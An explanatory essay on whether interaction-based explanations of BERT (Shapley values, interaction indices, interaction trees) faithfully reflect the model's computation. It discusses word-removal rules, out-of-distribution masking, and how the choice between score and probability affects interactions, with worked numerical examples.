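# Whether interaction-based explanations of BERT faithfully reflect what the model computes

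## What an interaction-based explanation of BERT claims

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. It turns text into vectors, and with one small added layer it can sort sentences into classes such as "positive" and "negative". Language-processing researchers still use it routinely in 2026. BERT computes its answers from more than a hundred million learned numbers, so inspecting those numbers does not show why it classified a particular sentence as positive. Some explanation methods instead score sets of words that act together, and often arrange these sets in a tree over the sentence. The tree is easy to read, but it is harder to establish whether it describes what BERT computes. The answer depends first on how one interprets the tree.

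### How BERT arrives at a score

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built the model on the encoder half of the Transformer, a standard network design. A sentence enters as a row of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, with a special classification token in front. Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers that also encodes its position. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, where self-attention recomputes the vector at every position as a weighted mix of the vectors at all positions, to the left and to the right. After one layer, the vector at each word's position already carries information from the rest of the sentence. This mixing makes BERT accurate, but it also prevents anyone from tracing an output back to one word at a time.

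Training has two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from unlabelled text, mainly by predicting tokens hidden from it. In fine-tuning, researchers add one output layer and adjust all the parameters on labelled examples of a particular task. Work on interactions often uses two tasks, SST-2 and CoLA. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In CoLA, it classifies a sentence as linguistically acceptable or not. The 12-layer model reached 93.5% accuracy on SST-2, which has 67,000 training sentences.

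For a classification task, the output layer takes the final vector of the classification token and computes one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. If there are two classes and their scores differ by *d*, the higher-scoring class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 4 gives about 0.982 and a gap of 8 gives about 0.9997, so a large change in the score can barely change the probability. The trees in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) are among the best-known interaction-based explanations of BERT. The paper uses the predicted class's score before softmax.

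### Why single-word scores mislead

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show a problem with methods that give each word its own score. These methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, but masking "never" turns the model's score from positive to negative.

Let *N* be the set of all words in the sentence, *S* the subset that is kept, and *v(S)* the model's score when a stand-in replaces the other words. An attribution is a score for one word's contribution to the output. The most common kind, the Shapley value, is the change in *v* from adding that word, averaged over all orders in which the words could be added. This table keeps "her acting … to impress" fixed and varies only the two remaining words. Its scores are invented for illustration.

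| Kept besides the rest | Score *v* | Score that the two word attributions imply |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 |
| "never" only | −1 | 2.5 |
| "fails" only | −2 | 1.5 |
| both | 3 | 3 |

Adding "never" first lowers the score by 2, and adding it after "fails" raises the score by 5. Its Shapley value is the average of these effects, +1.5. For "fails", the effects are −3 and +4, so its Shapley value is +0.5. Both values suggest mild praise, although either word alone lowers the score.

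An interaction is the part of a set of words' joint effect that the effects of its smaller parts do not account for; different indices measure it in different ways. Here the two words together raise the score by 2, where their separate effects of −2 and −3 would have lowered it by 5, so the interaction is +7. With *n* and *f* equal to 1 when "never" and "fails" are present and 0 otherwise, the formula

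*v* = 1 − 2*n* − 3*f* + 7*nf*

reproduces all four rows. A simple formula of this sort, which one reads off or fits from an explanation in order to predict *v(S)*, is a surrogate.

A tree adds nesting to the list of sets. Its leaves are the words, and each inner node joins two neighbouring groups that interact strongly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a novice, though neither does alone. Unlike a flat list of word scores, a tree can also show the order in which words combine. In one of their trees for a negative film review, the normally positive word "emotional" turns negative when it joins "inconsistent", and the pair then joins "a wildly".

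### Adding up, predicting, mirroring

Someone who presents a tree like this may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that, for this one sentence, its numbers sum to the difference between BERT's score for all the words and its score for none. A stronger claim is that one can use the numbers to predict what BERT will output when words are removed. The strongest is that the tree matches the steps of BERT's own computation, so that BERT combines "never" with "fails" at some stage and brings in "impress" afterwards.

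A correct sum confirms an explanation's arithmetic but is no evidence about BERT, because the definitions guarantee it. Shapley values satisfy Σφ(*a*) = *v(N)* − *v(∅)* for any function *v*, a property known as efficiency. The tree has a similar property. Zhang and colleagues define the interaction between two joined groups as the combined group's interaction minus the interactions of the two groups. Summed over all the joins, these differences telescope to the interaction of the whole sentence, and they would do so even for a tree drawn at random.

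An explanation's scores can add up to the model's output on the full sentence without predicting its outputs when words are removed. The word attributions in the table sum correctly for the full sentence but are far off in both rows where one word is missing. Without "never", they imply a score of 1.5, while the model gives −2. This is the normal case, because a six-word sentence has 64 masks (choices of which words to keep), while a tree over it has eleven nodes. A few numbers at each node cannot determine 64 outputs unless *v* happens to be simple. Storing an interaction for every subset of the words would recover all 64 outputs exactly, but that list would be as long as the table of outputs it replaces, so prediction is an interesting claim only when a few numbers recover many outputs.

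Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers attribution methods that are complete, meaning that the scores sum to the output minus a baseline, and linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature gets the score it would get by itself. Shapley-based scores are both. For such methods, and for model classes about as rich as ordinary neural networks, they show that uncountably many pairs of models share an attribution but behave arbitrarily differently near the input. A user who relies on the attribution alone therefore cannot be sure of inferring that behavior better than by random guessing. Their proof assumes continuous inputs, and they say that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. A word that is either kept or removed has only two values, so the theorem does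 not settle the matter for word removal, where the evidence consists of small examples like the one above.

There is another reason why an explanation that predicts a model's outputs may not mirror its computation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation can match the outputs almost perfectly while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that race carried weight, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that never uses race could have produced the same fit. *How do I fool you?* (2019) exploits this weakness deliberately, giving a classifier that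 relies on race and gender an explanation that looks accurate but mentions neither.

Word removal closes part of this gap. If deleting "never" changes the score, the output depends on "never", because nothing else in the sentence changed. But the deletion doesn't show how the network uses the word. The surrogate for the two words can equally be written as 1 − 2*n* + *f*(−3 + 7*n*). In this form "never" changes the contribution of "fails" from −3 to +4, as a negation would, whereas in the original form a detector for the whole phrase adds 7. One network could work in the first way and another in the second, and their outputs would agree on every mask, so any explanation computed from *v* alone, whether attribution, interaction or tree, would be identical for both.

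### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers usually discuss these claims under the name of faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A tree is more plausible if it agrees with grammar, so a linguist will like one that groups "in the sky", whether or not BERT treats those words as a unit. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two properties, because a judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a risk score may be worse off than one who sees none. They conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness.

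Jacovi and Goldberg's definition sounds like mirroring, but many of the tests they survey work with outputs. They link the two through what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation that predicts the model's outputs perfectly counts as faithful. The two networks for "never fails" are a counterexample, unless one declares that they reason alike because their outputs agree. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption without defending it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) rejects the inference from outputs to reasoning for explanations that a model writes about itself. It argues that output-only tests measure whether the outputs are consistent with one another, and that measuring faithfulness would require examining weights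 and circuits.

Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness, on either reading, a "unicorn". An explanation is an approximation and so loses information, which means it will disagree with the model on some inputs. A critic who looks long enough will find such an input for any method, so the verdict "not faithful" is uninformative. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or within a particular region of the inputs. For instance, a tree method might be faithful enough on short film reviews but not on CoLA. The argument is sound, but it leaves the field to decide what to measure and how much is enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

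One recent answer makes prediction the measure. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs. They let an observer guess the model's answer to a slightly altered question, once without the explanation and once with it, and compute

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

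A rise from 70% to 80% counts as one third of the possible gain. Across 18 large language models and 7,000 such pairs of questions, the models' own written explanations yielded gains of 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer.

The idea applies almost unchanged to word sets. A surrogate takes the place of the observer, and the related inputs are copies of the same sentence with words missing. Kang and colleagues score their surrogates by R², the share of the variance of *v* across random masks that the surrogate predicts, and call this score faithfulness. Both measures have the same form: one minus the ratio of the remaining error to the error of an uninformed guess.

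Isolated words do poorly by this standard. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) told an observer which token had mattered most to a question-answering model. The observer's exact-match accuracy in predicting the model's next answer changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points. Naming the most important sentence instead raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. This result fits the view that words explain little on their own, although a sentence is not an interaction and the task was very different from SST-2.

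An observer who already knows the task can spoil such a test. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models as observers and found that on several datasets they agreed with the explained model more than 70% of the time when given only a task description and the class names, and that explanations added little. The same would happen with a tree for "never fails to impress", since any English speaker can guess the effect of deleting "never". A surrogate has no such knowledge and must rely on the numbers in the explanation, so it is the cleaner observer for BERT.

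Even a clean test of prediction does not show that an explanation mirrors the model's internal computation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also judges explanations by how well they predict a model's response to edited inputs, and states that its explanations are claims about behaviour, not internal computation. The study gave observers three tools that read a model's internal activations, and none improved the predictions. Evidently, an explanation can predict a network's outputs without using information from inside it, and such information does not always improve prediction.

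### What "objectively" commits the tree to

Zhang and colleagues intend their tree to "objectively reflect interactions among words", to capture the "true interactions", and to reveal the signal processing in the network. Part of this is a claim of independence from human opinion. They contrast their method with parsers that learn to reproduce the grammar of human experts, and in that sense "objective" only means that plausibility played no part in building the tree. But signal processing happens inside a network step by step, so a tree that reveals it must mirror those steps, which is the strongest of the three claims.

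Zhang and colleagues start from the Shapley value, which they describe as the unique unbiased estimate of a word's contribution because it satisfies four axioms, including efficiency. The axioms determine how to divide a total fairly among the words, but they don't describe the order in which BERT's layers combine those words. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can annotate the true interactions in advance, since human understanding of a sentence need not match what the network encodes. They instead check the method indirectly by shuffling words and by using small logical functions whose structure is known. They add that one could build a tree for a feature in an intermediate layer instead of the final score. This would bring the method closer to the internal steps, but it would still record only how the feature responds when words are missing. In both versions, every number in the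 tree is derived from *v(S)*, so it depends on how BERT processes the padding vector that they substitute for each missing word.

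## Deciding what it means to remove a word

BERT takes a complete sequence of tokens, so to compute *v(S)* one has to decide what sequence to give it when words are removed. Deleting "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves "Her acting fails to impress", a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing "never" with a blank token shows that a word is missing but not which one. Filling the gap with likely words will often restore "never". These methods treat the word as absent, hidden, or unknown but guessable, and the same pair of words can interact differently under each method.

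### What can stand in for a word

| Removal rule | Runs of the classifier per mask | Positions of the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Padding token | 1 | unchanged |
| Mask token | 1 | unchanged |
| Zero vector | 1 | unchanged |
| Nothing, with the place hidden from attention | 1 | unchanged |
| Nothing, with the gap closed (deletion) | 1 | later words move left |
| Words sampled from a corpus | one per sample | unchanged |
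| Words sampled by a masked language model | one per sample, plus runs of the language model | unchanged |

Padding tokens bring short sentences up to the length of the longest one in a batch, and software normally hides them from attention. BERT is therefore not trained on visible padding tokens in mid-sentence. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) replaced the second comma of "It's also, clearly, great fun" with a padding token, and the predicted probability fell from 0.979 to 0.890. When they used the word "a" instead, it was 0.977. Measured with padding, the comma appears to contribute a good deal to the positive prediction. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless replace words with padding when they build their trees, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still uses it as the empty background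 for BERT.

Replacing a word with the mask token is better justified, because BERT learned in pre-training to treat the token as an unknown word. But ordinary fine-tuning data contain no mask tokens, so Kim and colleagues left this method out of their comparison. Masking also reveals how many word pieces are missing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the mask token to test interactions between pairs of tokens and between pairs of spans.

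Replacing a word's vector with zeros treats the origin of the embedding space as "no information", although training gives it no such meaning. The advantage is that one can multiply the vector by 0.25 as easily as by 0, so an optimiser can search for a mask gradually. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses zero vectors this way, but reports difficulties with classifiers that average over all tokens instead of using the classification token. Despite its name, the "zero erasure" of Kim and colleagues inserts the padding token, which is number 0 in BERT's vocabulary, so their results do not apply to zero vectors.

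Hiding a word from attention prevents every other position from using it, but the remaining words keep their position vectors, which leaves a gap in the numbering. Deleting the word closes the gap and sometimes leaves a grammatical sentence, but it also puts new words side by side, so a change in score may come from the new phrase rather than the lost word. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masking because deletion shifts positions and requires retokenizing the text. For BERT, deleting words and replacing them with mask tokens can give similar results on average. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) scored the impact of context both ways. The scores had the same sign in 13 of 14 task versions and a rank correlation of 0.87, though this doesn't guarantee that the two methods agree about two words in one sentence.

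Sampling replaces the blank with real words and averages the outputs. If one draws them from a corpus by frequency alone, one treats each word as independent of its neighbours and gets strings like "Her acting the fails to impress". A masked language model takes the neighbours into account. Kim and colleagues compute, for a class *y* and a missing word *i*,

p(*y* | rest) = Σ p(*y* | *w* in place *i*, rest) · p(*w* | rest),

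where the sum runs over candidate words *w* and BERT's own masked-word predictor supplies the last factor. For two missing words, the predictor first fills one place and then fills the other given the first. Trying every word in the vocabulary would be slow, so they skip candidates with a likelihood below 10⁻⁵. In their tests on SST-2, neutral words received an average score of 0.053, against 0.175 with padding, which suggests that padding credits words that matter little.

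The sampler was trained to fill gaps with about 15% of the tokens masked. Kim and colleagues stop one of their evaluations at 20% replacement because the sampler's quality may suffer beyond that. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) masked between one token and all of them in 1,000 texts. BERT's probabilities never became so uniform that it scored every word order alike, but the paper does not claim that the probabilities were accurate.

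A good sampler can also restore the word we meant to remove. In the invented "never fails" example, if the sampler puts "never" back 80% of the time when "fails" is present, the score without "never" becomes 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2 instead of −2. If the other scores stay the same, the interaction shrinks from 7 to 3, although the classifier has not changed.

### Half-empty sentences

An input is out-of-distribution when it does not come from the distribution of the training data. Interaction methods rely heavily on such inputs. A twelve-word sentence has 4,096 masks, and only 79 of them remove two words or fewer. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each possible number of words already present, so for that sentence, five sixths of the weight falls on comparisons where at least one version is missing three or more words. Some interaction indices even measure two words with all the others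 removed.

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked the most important tokens in a sentence one by one, replacing each with the unknown-word token, and tracked how the sentence's internal representation changed in BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure. On SST-2, where their sentences averaged about 12 tokens, two replacements were enough to move the representation far from the training data in a two-dimensional projection. Such projections distort distances, but the representation's cosine similarity to the average unmasked sentence also fell as they masked more tokens.

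One of their examples shows how the removal rule can matter more as more words are removed. The fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words" has a 99.1% probability of being positive. Removing "beautiful" and "images" lowers this to 96.4%, whether the words are deleted or replaced with the unknown-word token. Removing "solemn" as well lowers it to 88.0% with deletion and 71.7% with replacement, so the effect of "solemn" is about three times as large with replacement.

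A common complaint is that when replacing a word lowers the score, the cause could be either the loss of the word or the strangeness of the new input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that there is no ambiguity for one trained network, because someone replaced the word and the output changed. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and these scores may not. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token. The training data don't determine the output for that input, so it depends largely on the starting weights and the training settings, yet every word's score depends on that output.

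I accept both points because they concern different claims. A surrogate that predicts BERT's outputs on masked sentences describes BERT accurately, even if the sentences are odd. The claim that the same interactions matter when BERT processes ordinary reviews needs separate evidence, and outputs that depend more on the random seed than on the data are weak evidence for it.

Hase and colleagues tested how unusual each stand-in for a removed word is as input to a network. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds on SST-2 and on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens under five rules and compared the loss of accuracy. Because the tokens were chosen the same way for each rule, a larger loss suggests a more disruptive stand-in. Attention masking and the mask token reduced accuracy the least. For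 BERT on SST-2, accuracy with the better of the two was up to 2.4 percentage points higher than with the third-best rule, and accuracy with the zero vector was up to 10.5 points lower than with the mask token.

Sampling from a masked language model regularly did more than 10 points worse than the best rule, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the comparison was uneven. To save computation, Hase and colleagues used one random mask per sentence for sampling and a majority vote over ten masks for the other rules, and voting tends to raise accuracy. A sampled word can also change the meaning of a review, and when it does, a changed prediction doesn't show that the model was confused.

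### Training the model on incomplete sentences

One can train the model on inputs that contain the stand-in instead of looking for a harmless one. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every input to each training batch, keeping the original label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

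Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to every level of masking. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of each batch intact and masking the other half at rates drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. Accuracy on complete inputs did not fall, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. When every token is masked, the model can use only the length of the text, so it should do at least as well as always predicting the most common class. RoBERTa reached this baseline after masked fine-tuning but not after ordinary fine-tuning.

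Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to compare the network's internal activations on masked test sentences with those on masked validation sentences. Only the models with masked fine-tuning consistently passed, meaning that the test found no difference, which does not prove that none exists. They then ranked tokens by importance and masked the top ones. On SST-2, the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking was 51.6% when the ranking came from masking tokens one at a time, and 12.2% when it came from gradients. They did not measure interactions. They also did not compare these results with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the measurement invalid for models trained that way.

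The main objection is that the retrained network is a different model. If someone wants to know why an existing BERT classifier called a review positive, a tree for the retrained network does not answer the question, because two models with similar accuracy can have different interactions. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier methods that retrain a model only to evaluate an explanation. They propose deploying the model one measures. This works for someone about to train a classifier, but it does not validate published trees for models that were not trained this way.

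Retraining also changes what a missing word means. During training, "Her acting [blank] fails to impress" is labeled "positive", so the network learns that a blank may hide a negation. Its output becomes an estimate of the label given the visible words, much as with a sampler. This is a coherent definition of *v*, but the interaction between "never" and "fails" may shrink because the network has learned to allow for the hidden word.

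A lighter remedy corrects the network's outputs without changing the network. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) define missingness bias as the shift in predicted class frequencies between complete and masked inputs. They reduce it with a linear layer *Wz* + *b* on the class scores *z*, which they fit so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete one. Their language tests used Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. These tests don't show whether the correction works for BERT, but checking the class frequencies takes little compute for any classifier.

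This correction can improve single-word scores but also introduce an interaction of its own. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate layer for each masking rate. Suppose these layers add the constants *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to the score when zero, one or two words are missing. The interaction of any two words in the full sentence then changes by *b*₀ − 2*b*₁ + *b*₂.

One can also give heavily masked sentences less weight. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) fits a surrogate to random masks that keep each token with probability *p*, and sets *p* above 0.5 to stay near the original input. With *p* = 0.8, a twelve-word sentence loses 2.4 words on average. The resulting explanation supports a narrower claim, because the surrogate is fitted to few sentences that have lost most of their words.

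### Why masking scores do not rank models

If outputs on masked sentences depend on accidents of training, they are a poor basis for comparing two networks. Crothers and colleagues tested eight classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa model for each of four datasets. They masked tokens in order of importance until the predicted class changed, and defined fidelity as one minus the average share of tokens this took. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the two models had similar F1 scores, 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa, but their fidelity scores were 30.4 and 11.8. RoBERTa's predicted class never changed during masking on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

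The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that RoBERTa is harder to explain. About 91% of the comments are harmless, and a harmless comment with words missing is usually still harmless, so a model that keeps its answer may be right. Crothers and colleagues propose the name "sensitivity to iterative masking" for what such scores measure. They consider the scores useful for comparing explanations of the same model, but advise against using them to compare models. The same caution applies to AOPC, the average fall in the predicted class's probability as top-scored words are removed. It also applies to any claim that one network relies on interactions more than another because its interaction scores are larger.

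### Probability or score

The choice of output *v* matters as much as the choice of stand-in for the removed word. Suppose "brilliant" and "funny" each widen the gap between the positive and negative scores by 3, whether or not the other word is present.

| Kept besides the rest | Score gap | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| "brilliant" only | 3 | 0.953 |
| "funny" only | 3 | 0.953 |
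| both | 6 | 0.998 |

When measured on the score gap, the interaction is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. When measured on the probability, it is 0.998 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.500 = −0.408, so the words look redundant. The softmax alone produces this interaction, because once one word has raised the probability to 0.953, the other can add little. If the score gap without the two words is −6 instead of 0, the same additive effects give an interaction of +0.408, and the words seem to reinforce each other. The gap without the words is BERT's output on a masked sentence, so the choice of removal rule can change the sign of the interaction.

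Saturation can also hide an interaction. With gaps of 5, 7, 7 and 13, the two words have an interaction of +4 in the score gap but only −0.005 in the probability.

Zhang and colleagues use a single pre-softmax score, which avoids saturation but can change when the prediction doesn't, because adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change the softmax output. With two classes, if removing a word raises both scores by 2, *v* rises by 2 but the prediction stays the same. The gap between the two scores avoids both problems. It equals the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which Kim and colleagues use with a base-2 logarithm.

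Hase and colleagues compared explanation methods on two datasets by how well the selected tokens preserve or destroy a prediction, and found no notable difference in trends between probabilities and log-odds. Converting a gap into a probability keeps the masks in the same order from lowest to highest output, but it does not preserve interactions, because an interaction is a difference of differences. Probability is still a reasonable choice for someone who acts on the probability itself, as long as they do not read interactions in the probability as interactions in the score.

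### Stating *v* and changing the rule

Anyone who publishes an interaction tree should therefore state which fine-tuned model, stand-in, and output define *v*, and whether its units are words or word pieces. They should then repeat the analysis under a second removal rule. For an existing BERT classifier, attention masking and deletion make a useful pair, because masking leaves a gap where the word was and deletion closes it. Agreement between two kinds of blank token would be a weaker test. Removal rules also affect how well interaction methods recover artificial grammars, where the right answer is known.

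Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested explanations under deletion, attention masking and the mask token, and reported the average of the three. An average depends less on any one rule, but it conceals disagreement because interactions of +4 and −4 average to zero, as do two interactions of zero. It is better to show the results side by side and list the interactions that keep their sign and remain among the strongest under every rule, with the cutoff fixed in advance. An interaction that appears under only one rule may still be a real feature of how BERT handles that kind of removal, so it should be published with the rule named.

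## Computing interactions and building the tree

Once someone has chosen a replacement for missing words and an output to measure, *v* is a table with one number per mask, and the rest of an interaction tree follows from that table by arithmetic. The three-word example "never really fails", treated as a complete sentence and given invented scores, is short enough to work through by hand. "Never" and "fails" again have the strongest interaction, but now "really" stands between them.

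| Words kept | Score *v* | Harsanyi dividend |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | −1 |
| really | 0 | 0 |
| fails | −2 | −2 |
| never, really | −1 | 0 |
| never, fails | 2 | 5 |
| really, fails | −2 | 0 |
| never, really, fails | 3 | 1 |

The Harsanyi dividend of a set is what remains of its score after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subsets. For "never" and "fails" it is 2 − (−1) − (−2) = 5. For all three words it is 3 minus the sum of the other dividends, which is 2, so it is 1. In one formula,

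*d(S)* = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) · *v(T)*, summed over all subsets *T* of *S*.

The dividends hold the same information as the scores, because adding up the dividends of all subsets of *S* gives back *v(S)*.

Splitting each dividend equally among the words in its set is also a quick way to compute Shapley values. "Never" gets −1 + 5/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, "really" gets 1/3 = 0.33, and "fails" gets −2 + 5/2 + 1/3 = 0.83. These add up to 3, the score of the full sentence. "Really" receives a positive value although it changes the score only when both other words are present.

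### Where the larger interactions go

For a pair of words *i* and *j*, the basic measurement is a difference of differences,

Δ*ᵢⱼ(T)* = *v(T + i + j)* − *v(T + i)* − *v(T + j)* + *v(T)*,

where *T* is the set of other words present. For "never" and "fails" it is 5 when "really" is absent and 6 when "really" is present. For larger sets *S*, Δ*_S(T)* is the same kind of alternating sum over the subsets of *S*. A complete list of dividends records how the interaction depends on context, but a 14-word sentence has 16,383 of them. Interaction indices therefore usually report only small sets, and they differ in what they do with the effects of larger ones.

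The oldest of the three in common use is the Shapley interaction index. With *n* words in the sentence, it averages over contexts:

*I(S)* = Σ |*T*|! (*n* − |*S*| − |*T*|)! / (*n* − |*S*| + 1)! · Δ*_S(T)*, summed over all *T* that share no word with *S*.

With three words, both contexts of a pair have weight 1/2, so "never" and "fails" score (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5. For a pair, the index measures how much one word's Shapley value changes when the other word is always present rather than always absent. The Shapley value of "never" is 4.5 with "fails" always present and −1 with it always absent, a difference of 5.5. The index does not satisfy efficiency. The single-word scores are ordinary Shapley values and already sum to the full score, so adding the pair scores generally gives a different total.

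Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restored efficiency. One first chooses a maximum size *k*. Sets smaller than *k* get Δ*_S(∅)*, their dividend, and sets of size *k* get

*I(S)* = (*k*/*n*) Σ Δ*_S(T)* / C(*n* − 1, |*T*|),

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. Dividends of sets larger than *k* are shared out among their subsets of size *k*. In the example with *k* = 2, each pair gets a third of the three-way dividend, and "never" and "fails" score 5.33.

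Prediction is the starting point for Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*. They choose scores *E(T)* for all sets up to a maximum size ℓ so as to minimise

Σ μ(*S*) · (*v(S)* − Σ *E(T)*)², with μ(*S*) ∝ (*n* − 1) / (C(*n*, |*S*|) · |*S*| · (*n* − |*S*|)).

The inner sum runs over the subsets of *S* with at most ℓ words, and the fit must be exact for the empty sentence and the full sentence. The scores are therefore the coefficients of a surrogate model.

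| Set | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, *k* = 2 | Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1.83 | −1 | −1.17 |
| really | 0.33 | 0 | −0.17 |
| fails | 0.83 | −2 | −2.17 |
| never, really | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| never, fails | 5.5 | 5.33 | 5.5 |
| really, fails | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 | – | – |
| Sum | 10.5 | 3 | 3 |

All three indices are linear in *v*, treat interchangeable words alike, and give zero interaction to a word that never affects the score. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also preserve efficiency. Only one method has all four properties when only single words get scores, but many do when pairs get scores too, so each index needs a further condition. Shapley-Taylor requires that small sets receive nothing from the dividends of larger ones, and Faith-Shap requires that the scores fit *v* as closely as possible.

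The fit reduces the total prediction error. Faith-Shap scores predict *v* for each of the six incomplete versions of the sentence with an error of 1/6. Shapley-Taylor scores are exact for single words but off by 1/3 for each pair, so their total squared error is twice as large. Shapley interaction scores can't be used to predict *v* this way, since the scores for "never", "fails" and the pair add up to 8.17, while *v* is 2.

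Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for inflating interactions. Their example has three features that each add 1 and a three-way term that adds *c* when all are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair *c*/3, which sums to *c*, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair *c*/2. But Faith-Shap also gives each pair *c*/2 here, and it compensates by lowering each single-feature score by *c*/6. A pair score of *c*/2 is only too large in combination with the wrong single-feature scores. The same correction is available for the older index: subtract half of each pair score from the Shapley values of its two members. For three features this yields exactly the Faith-Shap scores. (Dhamdhere and colleagues propose this subtraction but print a reduction of *c*/3, with which the total would not add up.)

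Tsai and colleagues give an example in which scores for small sets lose too much information. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the group's score, and each pair lowers it by *p*. With *p* = 0.2, the full group scores 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0, and a person working alone also scores 0. All Shapley-Taylor interaction scores up to size two are zero, although a group of five scores 3. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example.

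This matters for BERT because the Shapley-Taylor score of a single word, for *k* of two or more, depends only on the empty sentence and on that word by itself, the inputs for which BERT's output is hardest to justify. Faith-Shap uses all masks but weights them unevenly. For a 14-word sentence, the weights above put about 34% of the total on masks that keep exactly one word or remove exactly one. Half of that share falls on one-word inputs, so a good fit by this measure is partly a good fit to sentences that nobody would write.

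Averaging over contexts can also erase an interaction. Suppose that *v* = 1 (a positive review) if at least two of three praising words are present, and *v* = 0 otherwise. Any two of these words interact by +1 when the third is absent and by −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index of every pair is therefore zero, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out for majority functions in general. With three words, Faith-Shap also gives each pair a score of zero, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. So a zero in the first or last column of the table above doesn't mean that two words act independently.

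### From interaction benefit to tree

A tree needs scores for groups of any size, since its upper nodes may cover most of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues define the interaction benefit of a set *S* as

*B([S])* = φ*([S])* − Σ φ*(a)*, summed over the words *a* in *S*.

Each φ is a Shapley value in a different game. In the game for φ([*S*]), the words of *S* form a single player, so they are either all present or all absent. In the game for φ(*a*), the word *a* is a player and the other words of *S* are always absent.

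For "never" and "fails", the fused player adds 2 when "really" is absent and 3 when it is present, an average of 2.5. "Never" without "fails" adds −1 in both cases, and "fails" without "never" adds −2. The benefit is 2.5 − (−1) − (−2) = 5.5. The same calculation gives 2 − 1.5 − 0 = 0.5 for "never really" and 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for "really fails".

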